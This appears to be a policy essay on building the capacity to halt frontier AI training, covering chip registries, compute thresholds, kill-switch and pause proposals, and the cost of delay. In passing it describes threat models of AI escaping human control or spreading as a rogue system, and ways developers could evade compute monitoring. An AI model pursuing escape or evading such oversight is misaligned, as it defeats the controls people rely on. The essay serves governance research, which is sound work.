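# Building the capacity to halt frontier AI before deciding to halt

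## What halt readiness means and how AI development could be stopped

Halt readiness is the technical, legal and diplomatic capacity of governments to stop the development of the most capable AI systems on demand. Its supporters want governments to build this capacity before anyone decides to stop. A government could build it and never use it, but one that decided to stop without it might be unable to locate the computers used to develop these systems.

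The fullest case for building the capacity comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) use "off switch" to mean the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure needed to shut down sufficiently dangerous AI projects worldwide, if that proves necessary. They hope the world will one day use it for a moratorium that could last decades, because they expect AI far beyond human ability to escape human control and probably to cause human extinction. They saw too little political will for a moratorium in 2025, so they mainly ask that humanity keep the option open.

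Their argument for being able to halt AI development is meant to work even for people who reject their forecast. They write that it "should be uncontroversial that humanity should be able to stop AI development" if it ever chooses to. Someone who finds talk of extinction overblown may still worry about AI helping terrorists with a biological weapon, and much the same monitoring and enforcement would address that risk. The infrastructure could take years to build, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agenda, so waiting for agreement about the danger means starting late.

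Calling halt readiness "uncontroversial" goes too far, though. Few people would object to the ability to stop in itself, but building it requires registers of who owns which chips, inspectors in data centres and new emergency powers, which can do harm even if no halt ever happens. Barnett and Scher concede part of this. They compare four possible futures and rate the off-switch path as low risk for loss of control, misuse and war, but middling for the risk of locking in a bad regime. Someone could consistently reject readiness because they fear governments more than AI, or because they oppose any halt and suspect that being able to halt makes one more likely. The argument does establish the narrower point that people can support readiness without first agreeing about extinction.

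In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have "the option to slow or ..." frontier development, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The day before, OpenAI had argued in a report that democratic governments must set the rules, which mostly concerns who should control a slowdown or pause. A month later, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz endorsed the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and stressed that it calls for preparation, not for a slowdown now.

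### Compute, and why most plans act on chips

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. It is a neural network, which consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of data through the network, and software repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model performs well. Inference means running the finished model, as happens each time someone asks a chatbot a question.

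Both consist of vast amounts of arithmetic. Compute is the amount of that arithmetic, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. AI chips are processors specialised for this arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, among the most common in mid-2025, cost around $30,000 and drew about as much power as an average American home, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an explainer on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Researchers now count other chips in "H100-equivalents".

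An AI developer needs data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made what has become the standard case for acting on compute. Chips are physical objects, so a government can block their sale and an owner can lock them away, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are files or ideas that many people can hold at once. Frontier training also needs so many chips that they are hard to hide. Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, the largest data centre in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), has about 1,037 megawatts of computing capacity, while the city of San Diego draws about 800 on average.

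Chips also make AI development measurable. Suppose a site holds 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second (about the speed of an H100), and runs them for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. It can't have performed more than

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 million ≈ 8.6 × 10²⁶ operations.

Inspectors can check compliance with a limit on training operations by counting the chips used and the days they ran, but they have no comparable way to measure how clever an algorithm is.

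The supply chain for advanced AI chips also depends on a few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the 200-ton lithography machines that the process requires. According to the same explainer, even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to reproduce this supply chain. Five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by the count of the research group Epoch AI.

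The remaining 29% is still almost 6 million H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then. Many of those belong to other well-known firms, but a small fraction of them, gathered in one place, would be enough for a large training run. Although chips are easier to find than algorithms, nobody has found them all. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* project tracks 86 big sites but accounts for only an estimated 44% of global AI compute.

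Chip controls also leave some dangers unaddressed. Sastry and colleagues warn that a small, specialised model can have dangerous capabilities without needing much compute. Chip controls suit frontier AI because training it takes so much compute, an amount that has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, according to a United Nations brief (2025).

### Why training is easier to stop than inference

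*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can then run on a single cluster of only a few. The gap may be wider by now, since Epoch AI put the leading data centres of mid-2024 at 100,000 H100-equivalents and projected 1.4 million for the largest of 2026. A government therefore has to watch a limited number of very large buildings to prevent training, but it may have to find one rack of servers in an office basement to prevent inference.

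A few chips can run one copy of a model, but serving the public takes far more. OpenAI has around a billion users, and in 2025 it split its compute about evenly between inference and R&D, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports. Shutting down a commercial chatbot is therefore no harder than stopping a training run, but an undeclared copy would be harder to stop.

Copies of a model's weights are easy to make. The weights of the leading openly available models come to about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Ordinary training also produces duplicates, since developers spread the model over many chips and save checkpoints. A government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem, and this is his main reason for stopping before such a model exists. His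 plan prohibits training above a compute threshold but lets existing models keep running, because he judges that they can't cause a catastrophe. Once that is no longer true, inspectors would have to cover small clusters as well, which Barnett doubts would be feasible. His threshold for catastrophic danger is low, since it includes any model that could substantially help to build a more dangerous one.

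Letting inference continue during a halt limits the economic damage, but it makes it harder to verify that training has stopped. Most chips that run AI can also train it, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its work on verification explains, so someone has to test an operator's claim that its chips only answer customers' questions. The crude alternative is to cut the power and let foreign inspectors confirm that the machines are off. That is clear evidence that training has stopped, but it also stops everything the existing models were doing.

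Training and inference are also harder to separate than they used to be. Developers increasingly get better results by letting a trained model compute for longer on each problem. Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the consequences depend on where this extra inference happens. If it happens mainly when customers use the model, a stolen copy matters somewhat less, because the thief also needs the chips to run it at full capability. But a threshold based on training compute would then miss part of what makes a model capable. Developers can also use the extra inference to train models, and a halt on training would have to cover that.

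### Halts, pauses, pacing and kill switches

If a company has one model serving customers and is training a stronger successor, a single-model shutdown turns off the current model, or just one agent that has misbehaved, while the successor's training continues. A halt stops work on the successor and on those of every competitor it covers, but may leave the current model in service. Barnett and Scher use "Halt" more broadly, to cover dangerous deployment as well as development. A pause is a halt intended to be temporary. Barnett and Scher envision a pause of months to years, and would like a moratorium of years or decades to follow it. Pacing delays the successor but lets the company finish it.

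Public debate doesn't keep these ideas separate. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to momentum for "an AI pause or pacing mechanism" as if it were one thing. The term "kill switch" is used even more loosely. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to do so in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Two months later, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* applied the term to OpenAI's internal emergency brake, a Salesforce product that blocks an AI agent's credentials, and a proposal for chips that won't run without a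 licence. *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, finds a similar range in the engineering, from blocking one internet address to disconnecting an entire data centre. MIRI's term "off switch" has also caused confusion. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that "branding is hard" and explained that building an off switch doesn't mean shutting down all AI development, according to the committee's record on openparliament.ca.

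Confusing the ability to turn off a model with the ability to halt AI development has practical consequences. A law that guarantees every developer can turn off its own model gives nobody the means to stop the next training run, least of all one in another country. In summer 2026, Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with US export controls (Fortune, 2026). This interrupted service but did not stop frontier training generally.

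Pessimism about containing a rogue AI also affects how people judge the feasibility of halting training. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that a local shutdown is technically trivial ("You literally unplug a cable") and a global one "almost impossible". He was discussing how to contain a rogue system that is already running. Training is an easier target because the clusters that matter are few and very large, though halting it requires the cooperation of whoever controls them.

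Barnett concludes that slowing or steering AI, by contrast, requires largely the same infrastructure as halting it. A state that only slows its developers still has to see what they are training, and will want proof that rivals are slowing too. He makes an exception for governments that accept much weaker assurance, such as those relying on legal liability or on companies' own safety reports. For other governments, disagreement over whether to slow or halt AI is no reason to delay building the infrastructure.

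That groundwork divides into six tasks.

1. **Locate the chips.** Officials can't switch off or inspect a machine they don't know about.
2. **Adapt existing controls.** Export rules and cloud companies' customer checks already generate some records of who buys chips and who rents them, and building on those is quicker than starting afresh.
3. **Create the legal power.** Without clear authority to order a halt, a government may spend the emergency arguing in court about whether it can act.
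4. **Stop the machines and check them.** An order has no effect until somebody ends the training run, and other countries will want evidence that it stays ended.
5. **Learn from existing emergency systems.** Refineries and chemical plants have long had shutdown procedures, and their operators know a good deal about how these fail.
6. **Agree terms between states.** A country that stops alone risks falling behind its rivals, and a crisis is a bad time to begin negotiating with them.

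## The published proposals since 2023 and what each would build

The published proposals give these six tasks very different weight, mostly because they differ on what should trigger a halt. Some would halt when a model fails a safety test, others would act based on the amount of compute in a training run, and one would begin only after AI has done serious harm. The trigger largely determines what someone has to build beforehand.

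### Early designs, from 2023

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, September 2023) proposes a scheme that relies on testing models rather than controlling chips. Developers check each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to design a biological weapon. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models, and holds back related research. Competitors hear of the failure and pause similar work. They all resume once the failure has been investigated and the models meet a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

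Several parties could make the decision to pause. In the loosest version, each company decides for itself, under public pressure. Companies could instead sign a contract and decide together, give the decision to one outside auditor who tests everyone's models, or answer to a regulator under a new law. Alaga and Schuett wanted a law eventually and thought the shared auditor especially promising in the meantime. They worried that a company under contract could pay the penalty and carry on, and that an agreement between competitors to stop work might break US or EU antitrust law. They left open how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause, and which models count as "similar". The definition of "similar" determines whether one failed test stops a single product line or most of the industry.

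A proposal for US legislation, also from 2023, gave the decision to the government. A new federal regulator would license the most advanced models, track who owns the largest computing clusters, and have the power to order a developer to stop in an emergency. If the risk was serious enough, it could start a moratorium, which the President and eventually Congress would have to confirm. Its author already favored readiness over an immediate pause, expecting a six-month pause to achieve little because companies would spend it stockpiling chips and improving their algorithms. The proposal doesn't define how serious the risk must be, and the regulator's powers would end at the US border, although the author hoped an international agency would follow.

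*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, an undated post by the campaign group ControlAI that seems to come from the same year, proposes shutdown procedures at three levels. Under the proposal, company staff could shut down their own systems quickly, and a government could shut down several companies' systems at once. World leaders could warn one another that a model of a certain size had proved catastrophically dangerous, so that every country could switch off models near that size. ControlAI would test these procedures by turning off every advanced AI service for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that refused. The post doesn't explain how a government would reach the machines or what evidence would justify a shutdown. The drill would mainly rehearse interrupting services to customers, not stopping a training run.

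### The "Pause Button" of June 2025

By 2025 the most detailed designs had moved from testing models to controlling hardware. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe a "Compute Pause Button" to prevent training runs above a set amount of compute. Most are independent researchers who worked together through the AI Safety Camp research programme, and one belongs to the campaign group PauseAI. They prefer a compute limit to a failed test as the trigger because testers can only find the dangers they think to look for. A compute limit can also stop a run before the model is finished.

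They don't settle on a limit, but they mention two figures that often appear in regulatory proposals: 10²⁵ operations for a training run and 10²⁰ operations a second for a cluster. It is worth putting these together. A cluster of that speed, roughly 100,000 H100s, would reach the training limit in

10²⁵ ÷ 10²⁰ = 100,000 seconds,

or about 28 hours if it ran at full speed. Officials who rely on noticing a forbidden run while it is under way would have about a day to act.

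This is one reason to build the limit into the machines, which Al Ramiah and colleagues call the technical part of their design. The traceability part would track chip-making equipment, finished chips and the customers who rent those chips. The regulatory part consists of production quotas and export controls and supplies the legal authority for the other two. They compare the three parts to the legs of a tripod, which is liable to collapse if it loses one.

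The technical part is the weakest at present. The paper's most ambitious device seals each chip in a tamper-proof box with a second processor, which watches the chip's work and can stop it at the limit. This needs several years of research. Operating licences that chips must renew could arrive within a year through a firmware update, but a well-resourced owner might tamper with them. A third option is to restrict how fast chips can exchange data, so that nobody can assemble a large cluster. The paper acknowledges that this is becoming less effective, since Google DeepMind researchers have trained models across distant sites with about a hundredth of the bandwidth that developers used to need. A developer might also split one large training run into many small ones that each stay under the limit.

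The name "Pause Button" is slightly misleading, because most of the design is a permanent limit on every training run, whether or not there is an emergency. The closest thing to a button someone could press is the licensing authority's power to refuse renewals. The paper gives no firm answer on who would hold that power. It favours an international body modelled on the inspectorates for nuclear and chemical weapons, but at different points suggests convening one under the G7, the OECD or the UN, or an alliance of chip-producing countries.

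The limit also has to fall over time, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel lower it whenever a new model matches earlier performance with less compute. They leave the choice of performance tests to further research, and they say they have not solved the problem of political will.

### MIRI's list of technical requirements

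Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (MIRI, July 2025) tried in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* to identify the parts a government would need under several designs, which it might want to know before choosing one. They list 35 measures in six groups and grade the technological readiness of each. "High" means that no technological hurdle remains. "Medium" means that implementing the measure would take significant effort. "Low" means that no working prototype exists, or that nobody has yet defined important parts of the measure.

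- Chip location. Authorities could already follow shipments through manufacturers and distributors, inspect data centres and monitor them continuously (all high). Gathering chips into a few registered sites scores medium. Chips with secure features that report their location score low.
- Chip manufacturing. Spotting new chip factories and confirming that an existing one has shut down both score high. Restricting equipment and materials is medium, as is inspecting working factories. Checking that new chips contain the required control features is low.
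- Compute monitoring. Setting a compute threshold and imposing controls on a whole data centre are high. Defining dangerous levels of capability, deciding which data centres need monitoring, and making chips that can only run finished models are medium. Control through chip features or software is low, and so is monitoring consumer computers.
- Non-compute monitoring. Mandatory reporting of capabilities, outside evaluations, protection for whistleblowers and espionage are all high. Wider safety inspections and auditors embedded in companies are medium, and AI systems that audit developers are low.
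- Limiting proliferation. Companies can already restrict who uses a model and decline to publish its weights (high). Protecting weights and algorithmic secrets from theft is medium. Models that run only on particular hardware, or that nobody can retrain for dangerous uses, are low.
- Research. Tracking important researchers is high, and so is writing a ban on AI research into the rules that models follow. Prohibiting particular lines of algorithmic research and watching researchers' computers are medium.

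By this count 15 measures are high, 12 medium and 8 low, but the grades cover only technology. Espionage, following individual scientists and closing a chip factory all score "high", though a government could find any of them illegal, ruinously expensive or likely to start a conflict. Barnett and colleagues call their assessments "preliminary best estimates", so the difference between neighbouring grades may not mean much.

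At least one grade is out of date. "Low" no longer fits location tracking, and "medium" seems about right. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, must use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which lets customers verify where their chips are. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Two months earlier, *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's CSET, had concluded that regulators could deploy location verification at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but that its shortcomings had received too little attention. Location tracking doesn't deserve a higher grade yet, because the tool reaches only a small part of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, and a tool that cooperative customers run for an audit is easier to build than one that works on an owner who wants to hide.

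Mandatory reporting, which already had a high grade, has also advanced. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws cover part of the non-compute group.

### Five plans for using those measures

Barnett and colleagues next judged which measures five different plans would require. Two of the plans are their own.

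In the paper's Last-minute Wake-up scenario, world leaders do little until AI is very advanced and has caused substantial harm. They deal with the emergency, then impose worldwide monitoring of compute and strict limits on training. Because dangerous models might already exist by then, governments might also have to restrict inference, ban some algorithmic research and, if the models had spread widely, monitor consumer computers. They might not even get through the emergency. For a rogue system that has spread to personal computers, the paper proposes only research into cutting off parts of the electricity grid, electromagnetic pulse weapons and cyberweapons, and it leaves open whether shutting the system down is feasible.

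Their Chip Production Moratorium would start much earlier. Governments would stop the production of new AI chips worldwide, on the theory that the hardware for dangerous AI may not exist yet. Only a few dozen advanced factories matter, and rival states can easily check that these are idle. Inspectors would not have to work out what existing chips are being used for, which is harder. One country might impose the moratorium alone as a last resort, although Barnett and colleagues don't explain how. The plan becomes less useful with each month of production. They cite a forecast that AI compute would grow tenfold in two years, which at a steady rate means roughly a fivefold increase in the 17 months since they published.

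*A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues (2024), combines national licensing with a treaty to prevent superintelligence for two decades. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) relies on hardware-enforced compute limits, plus stricter liability for systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), relies instead on deterrence. States would threaten to sabotage each other's most destabilising AI projects, while keeping chips and model weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

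Despite these differences, all five plans require substantial control over compute, whether through tracking chips, monitoring data centres or restricting production. Most also require governments or companies to keep powerful models from spreading, and most rely on measures that scored "low". Those who wrote the three outside plans have not necessarily endorsed this reading. Still, it suggests that a government can begin tracking chips before deciding which plan it prefers.

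### The lawmakers' call for a pacing framework

*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), published a few weeks after the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, called on every frontier developer to establish a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework immediately. The companies would negotiate it among themselves, and third parties would verify that they kept to it. It would last until progress on safety and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) had "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capability. The five legislators, who sponsored the three state laws, propose this in addition to state, federal and international action because they expect AI to advance faster than governments can respond.

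Their statement is one page long and leaves almost everything to the negotiators. It contains no speed limit, no measure of progress on alignment, no named verifier and no penalty. They ask only for pacing, not a halt.

The legislators' proposal closely resembles the contract version of coordinated pausing and has the same antitrust problem, which the legislators don't mention. Alaga and Schuett thought that separate agreements between each company and a third party would probably be safe, but the legislators asked for joint negotiation, which is riskier. One remedy the 2023 paper suggests is Section 708 of the US Defense Production Act, which can protect cooperating companies from antitrust liability and which the federal government used during the COVID-19 pandemic. Using it would require federal involvement, which would weaken the proposal's main attraction, that it doesn't have to wait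 for the federal government.

| Proposal | Built beforehand | What sets it off | Who decides | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing, Alaga and Schuett, 2023 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, a way to notify competitors | A model fails its tests | Companies, an auditor or a regulator, depending on the version | How dangerous is too dangerous, and which models are "similar" |
| US regulator, 2023 | Licensing, records of large clusters, emergency powers | An emergency or serious risk | The regulator, then the President and Congress | The level of risk |
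| Kill switch, ControlAI, undated | Shutdown procedures, links between leaders, regular drills | Evidence that a system is dangerous | Company staff, governments or world leaders | The technical means and the standard of evidence |
| Compute Pause Button, Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | Controls in chips, a chip registry, production and export rules | A training run reaches the compute limit | An international body | The limit, and who controls the body |
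| Last-minute Wake-up, Barnett and colleagues, 2025 | Emergency shutdown tools, compute monitoring | Substantial harm | World leaders | How much harm, and which AI uses could continue |
| Chip Production Moratorium, Barnett and colleagues, 2025 | Means of watching chip factories | No particular event; earlier is better | Governments together, or one alone | How one country could impose it |
| Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, Bores and colleagues, 2026 | An agreement between companies, outside verifiers | Nothing specific; it would start at once | The companies | The pace, the verifier and the penalties |

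### Companies, one government or many

All of these designs depend on somebody being able to monitor developers, by testing their models or tracking their chips. Nearly all of them also leave vague what would trigger a pause, because the threshold is hard to set. Alaga and Schuett point out that a pause is so disruptive that it should be rare, but that a threshold high enough to make it rare may miss a dangerous model. Nobody has worked out where to set the threshold, and any compute figure will go out of date as algorithms improve.

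Officials can register chips and train inspectors without knowing the exact level of danger at which they would order a halt, so the lack of a set threshold is a smaller problem for readiness than it seems. They do need to know who will make the decision, because that person or body will have to judge during a crisis whether the danger justifies a halt. The main choice is therefore between a halt that companies run, one that a national government orders, and one that several states carry out together.

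Companies could start soonest, since they already test their models and can agree to an outside auditor without a new law. But their agreement would bind only those who join, and Alaga and Schuett warn that a single developer outside the scheme might cause severe harm. They also think a democratically legitimate body should be involved if the danger to the public is real.

A national government can compel unwilling companies to take part. In the United States, this would cover most of the world's AI compute, which five American companies hold. It would not, however, stop a Chinese developer or prove to Beijing that the American halt was genuine. An international arrangement, such as the treaty MIRI has drafted, would address both problems. But it is likely to be the slowest route, and it depends most on tamper-resistant monitoring, which received MIRI's lowest grade.

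A country could pursue all three at once, and several authors expect company agreements or national laws to lead to something broader. But officials have limited time and money, and the national route is the best use of them. Chip records and a clear legal power to order a halt are useful at home even if no treaty follows, and a state would need both to carry out its side of a treaty. A company agreement produces some good tests and an experienced auditor, but no means of stopping a developer that withdraws.

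## How early the work must start

The means to halt AI take years to build, so a government also has to decide when to begin. Waiting would save resources if the danger never comes, but Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they want to use it. He lists fifteen developments that would weaken or remove that ability, sorts them into four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

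| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Operators defeat the monitoring of their chips | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | |
| Compute thresholds | | Training spreads over many small clusters; limits on research fail | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need far less training compute |
| Dangerous models | | | Somebody trains one, releases one, or releases one that can run without human help |
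| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; nobody enforces the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads to more countries, or the US and China go to war | |

Barnett worries less about the few large data centres than about the absolute number of chips elsewhere, since a hidden stock only has to be big enough for one dangerous training run. Smuggling adds to that stock, and governments might too, because a state that expects a worldwide ban has a reason to stockpile chips beforehand. Preparing a halt in public could therefore set off hoarding, which is a good reason to start chip records before treaty talks.

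To stop developers from splitting a large training run among small clusters, governments could cap the memory of unmonitored clusters, or ask internet providers to look for the traffic that distributed training produces. Barnett also thinks that a halt of more than a few months would need some limits on AI research. Officials might enforce these limits partly by interviewing the fairly small number of people able to advance the frontier, but interviews would stop working if AI systems could do the research instead.

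Barnett rates three of the five political developments as reversible and none as almost impossible to reverse, even though politics looks like the biggest obstacle to a halt today. He points out that the US and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. A bad enough accident could change leaders' minds within a week, but it wouldn't retrieve published model weights or make algorithms less efficient. The best argument for preparing while few people want a halt is that leaders could otherwise decide to halt after they have lost the ability to do it.

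The ratings are Barnett's own judgement. He gives no method for them, and his recommendations don't fully fit them. He asks governments to track chips, keep chip-making concentrated in a few places, develop monitoring, follow AI capabilities and talk to rivals. Only an actual halt would slow algorithmic progress or prevent anyone from training a dangerous model. Preparation therefore stays useful for a limited time, which depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve.

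### How algorithmic progress shrinks the target

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. Suppose a capability needs 100,000 chips today, and the length of the training run stays fixed. After two years it would need

100,000 ÷ 3² ≈ 11,000 chips at the slow rate, or

100,000 ÷ 60² ≈ 28 chips at the fast one.

At about $30,000 a chip, the larger cluster would cost roughly $330 million and the smaller one $840,000. A registry of big data centres would cover the larger cluster, but to cover the smaller one it would have to list individual servers, including those of universities and medium-sized companies.

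Neither end of the range is a good best estimate. The 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), which compares models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of a series of scores on a benchmark index, Scher measured how quickly the lowest training compute used to reach that score fell. The weighted average was a factor of about 60 per year, but the median was 16, and results for individual scores ranged from about 2 to 30,000. Scher's best guess is 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. A commenter objected that developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, which exaggerates progress, and Scher accepted this as an important limitation.

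The 3 comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues that covers only pre-training, the first main stage of training, and only through 2023. It leaves out later stages, which developers now rely on heavily to make models reason. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of 6. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these and other studies and estimates about 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Ten is the most reasonable planning figure because it is meant to cover every stage of training, but plans should not rely on it alone.

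The lower figures don't all measure the same thing, so they support one another less than they seem to. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of around 3 or 4 times a year, including a guess of 4 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. One of the three, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), concerns the cost of running models, which is a separate problem for a halt. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates, mainly to measure running costs, and got about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, a job that takes 64 chips today would take about 10 in two years, so undeclared copies of a model would also get easier to hide.

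Suppose a registry lists only sites with at least 1,000 chips. The table shows how long it would cover the 100,000-chip capability.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips needed after two years | Time until 1,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 11,000 | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 2,800 | 2.6 years |
| 10 times | 1,000 | 2 years |
| 20 times | 250 | 1.5 years |
| 60 times | 28 | 1.1 years |

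It is easier to record every chip as it leaves the factory and decide later which owners to inspect. If officials instead lowered the cutoff later, they would have to trace small batches of chips that dealers had sold years before.

### Whether compute stays decisive

If a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model, chip records would be useless, and Barnett accepts that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible. Some evidence suggests this is further off than the table implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) describes small experiments in which the most important improvements helped more as the training run grew. An earlier estimate put ten years of algorithmic progress at 22,000-fold, but the gain might be only 20-fold for a tiny run of 10¹⁶ operations. Repeatedly dividing by 60 would then overstate the fall in required compute, since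 each year's improvement applies to a smaller run than the last.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that the apparent algorithmic gains would have been much smaller if compute had not grown. A halt would end that growth and some of the algorithmic progress that would undermine it, which is a reason to expect a halt to last longer. But that progress continues until the halt begins, so this is only a weak reason to start the work late. The evidence is also thin. Epoch AI notes that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, while the conclusions extend to 10²³.

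AI that does research could make compute limits less effective. If models can improve algorithms using a fixed stock of chips, progress will continue even when the number of chips is frozen. Tadepalli found that progress became self-accelerating in 49% of simulations, though he warns against reading this as a probability. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues calculate that this would happen if a one-point rise on a standard capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the gain at 9% for the period since coding agents appeared, and think it has been increasing. In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), the evaluation group METR found no appreciable acceleration in public records of algorithmic optimisation, but those records omit whatever companies keep secret.

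Barnett argues that no clear warning marks the point of no return, because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, and nobody knows what a model will be able to do until someone trains it. A measured return close to the 15% threshold would give some warning. But Cunningham and colleagues made only a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and AI companies hold the data for a better one. A government that hopes to wait for this warning must first require companies to report that data.

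Barnett concludes that governments should act early because they can't see the threshold. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't include a date. It would have applied five years ago, and it would still apply after governments had passed the threshold and preparation had become pointless.

### What delay costs

A simple rule is to prepare if

*p* × *g* × *L* > *C*.

Here *p* is the chance that governments will want a halt, and *g* is the amount by which preparation raises the chance that the halt works. *L* is the loss a working halt would avert, minus the AI benefits it would delay. *C* is the total downside of preparing, including harm from misuse of the new powers and any chance that preparation displaces an immediate pause.

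The figures that follow are illustrative. Suppose *p* is 10%, preparation raises the chance of success from 30% to 50%, and *L* is $10 trillion. The expected benefit is then 0.1 × 0.2 × $10 trillion, or $200 billion.

That assumes the system is ready at once. Suppose instead that it takes three years to build and that the 10% is spread evenly over the next ten years. Suppose also that each year of delay cuts *g* by a fifth, as chips spread and algorithms improve.

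| Work starts | Chance that governments want a halt once the system is ready | Gain in the chance of success | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 7% | 20 points | $140 billion |
| In 1 year | 6% | 16 points | $96 billion |
| In 2 years | 5% | 12.8 points | $64 billion |
| In 3 years | 4% | 10.2 points | $41 billion |
| In 5 years | 2% | 6.6 points | $13 billion |

If *C* is $20 billion, the work is still worth starting in three years, but not in five. But the rule only compares preparing with never preparing, and the realistic alternative is to prepare next year, when officials will know more. In this example, a year's delay loses $44 billion and could save at most the $20 billion cost, unless waiting also leads to a better system. If the chance of wanting a halt is only 1% over the decade, however, starting now has an expected benefit of $14 billion, which is less than it costs,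 so the government should wait for more evidence.

The rule justifies almost anything if *L* is large enough. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should spend on preparing for transformative AI even if there is a 95% chance of wasting the money, because the stakes would justify it a thousand times over. Their argument is persuasive about money but much less so about other harms. They make an exception for harm to innovation, and they leave broader emergency powers out of their recommendations because governments could abuse them. A halt needs some such powers, so their argument supports only part of the preparation for one.

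### The case for waiting

Winter and Bullock want governments to hire experts, gather information and build testing capacity now, but to hold off on restrictive rules. They point to the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. Governments also tend to keep rules once they adopt them, which is a particular problem for a compute threshold that has to keep falling.

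Preparation might also encourage premature regulation. Bullock (2026) acknowledges the libertarian worry that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them, and says he can't promise that nobody will abuse those powers. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* warns that badly timed or badly run restraint could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer, though the paper still favours building the ability to restrain AI.

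The prospect of better monitoring technology is the strongest practical reason to wait. A government that mandates an immature design for location reporting or built-in limits could be stuck with it. Waiting may also do less harm than it seems to. If AI compute grows tenfold in two years, today's chips will make up only a tenth of the total, and a good design introduced in 2028 would still reach most later hardware.

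But that tenth is about 20 million H100-equivalents, enough for 20,000 clusters of 1,000 chips. No later design can show who bought them. Governments can reasonably wait to set a compute threshold or require a particular chip feature, but they should start recording sales now, while sellers still have the paperwork.

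## Finding and registering AI chips

A chip registry is an official record of which AI chips exist, who holds them and where they are. Officials would build it in five steps: collect the makers' sales records, add later owners, compare the list with outside evidence, inspect a sample, and keep the registry up to date. The first step is fairly easy, but the later ones get harder because they involve chips that somebody may be hiding.

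### Building the registry

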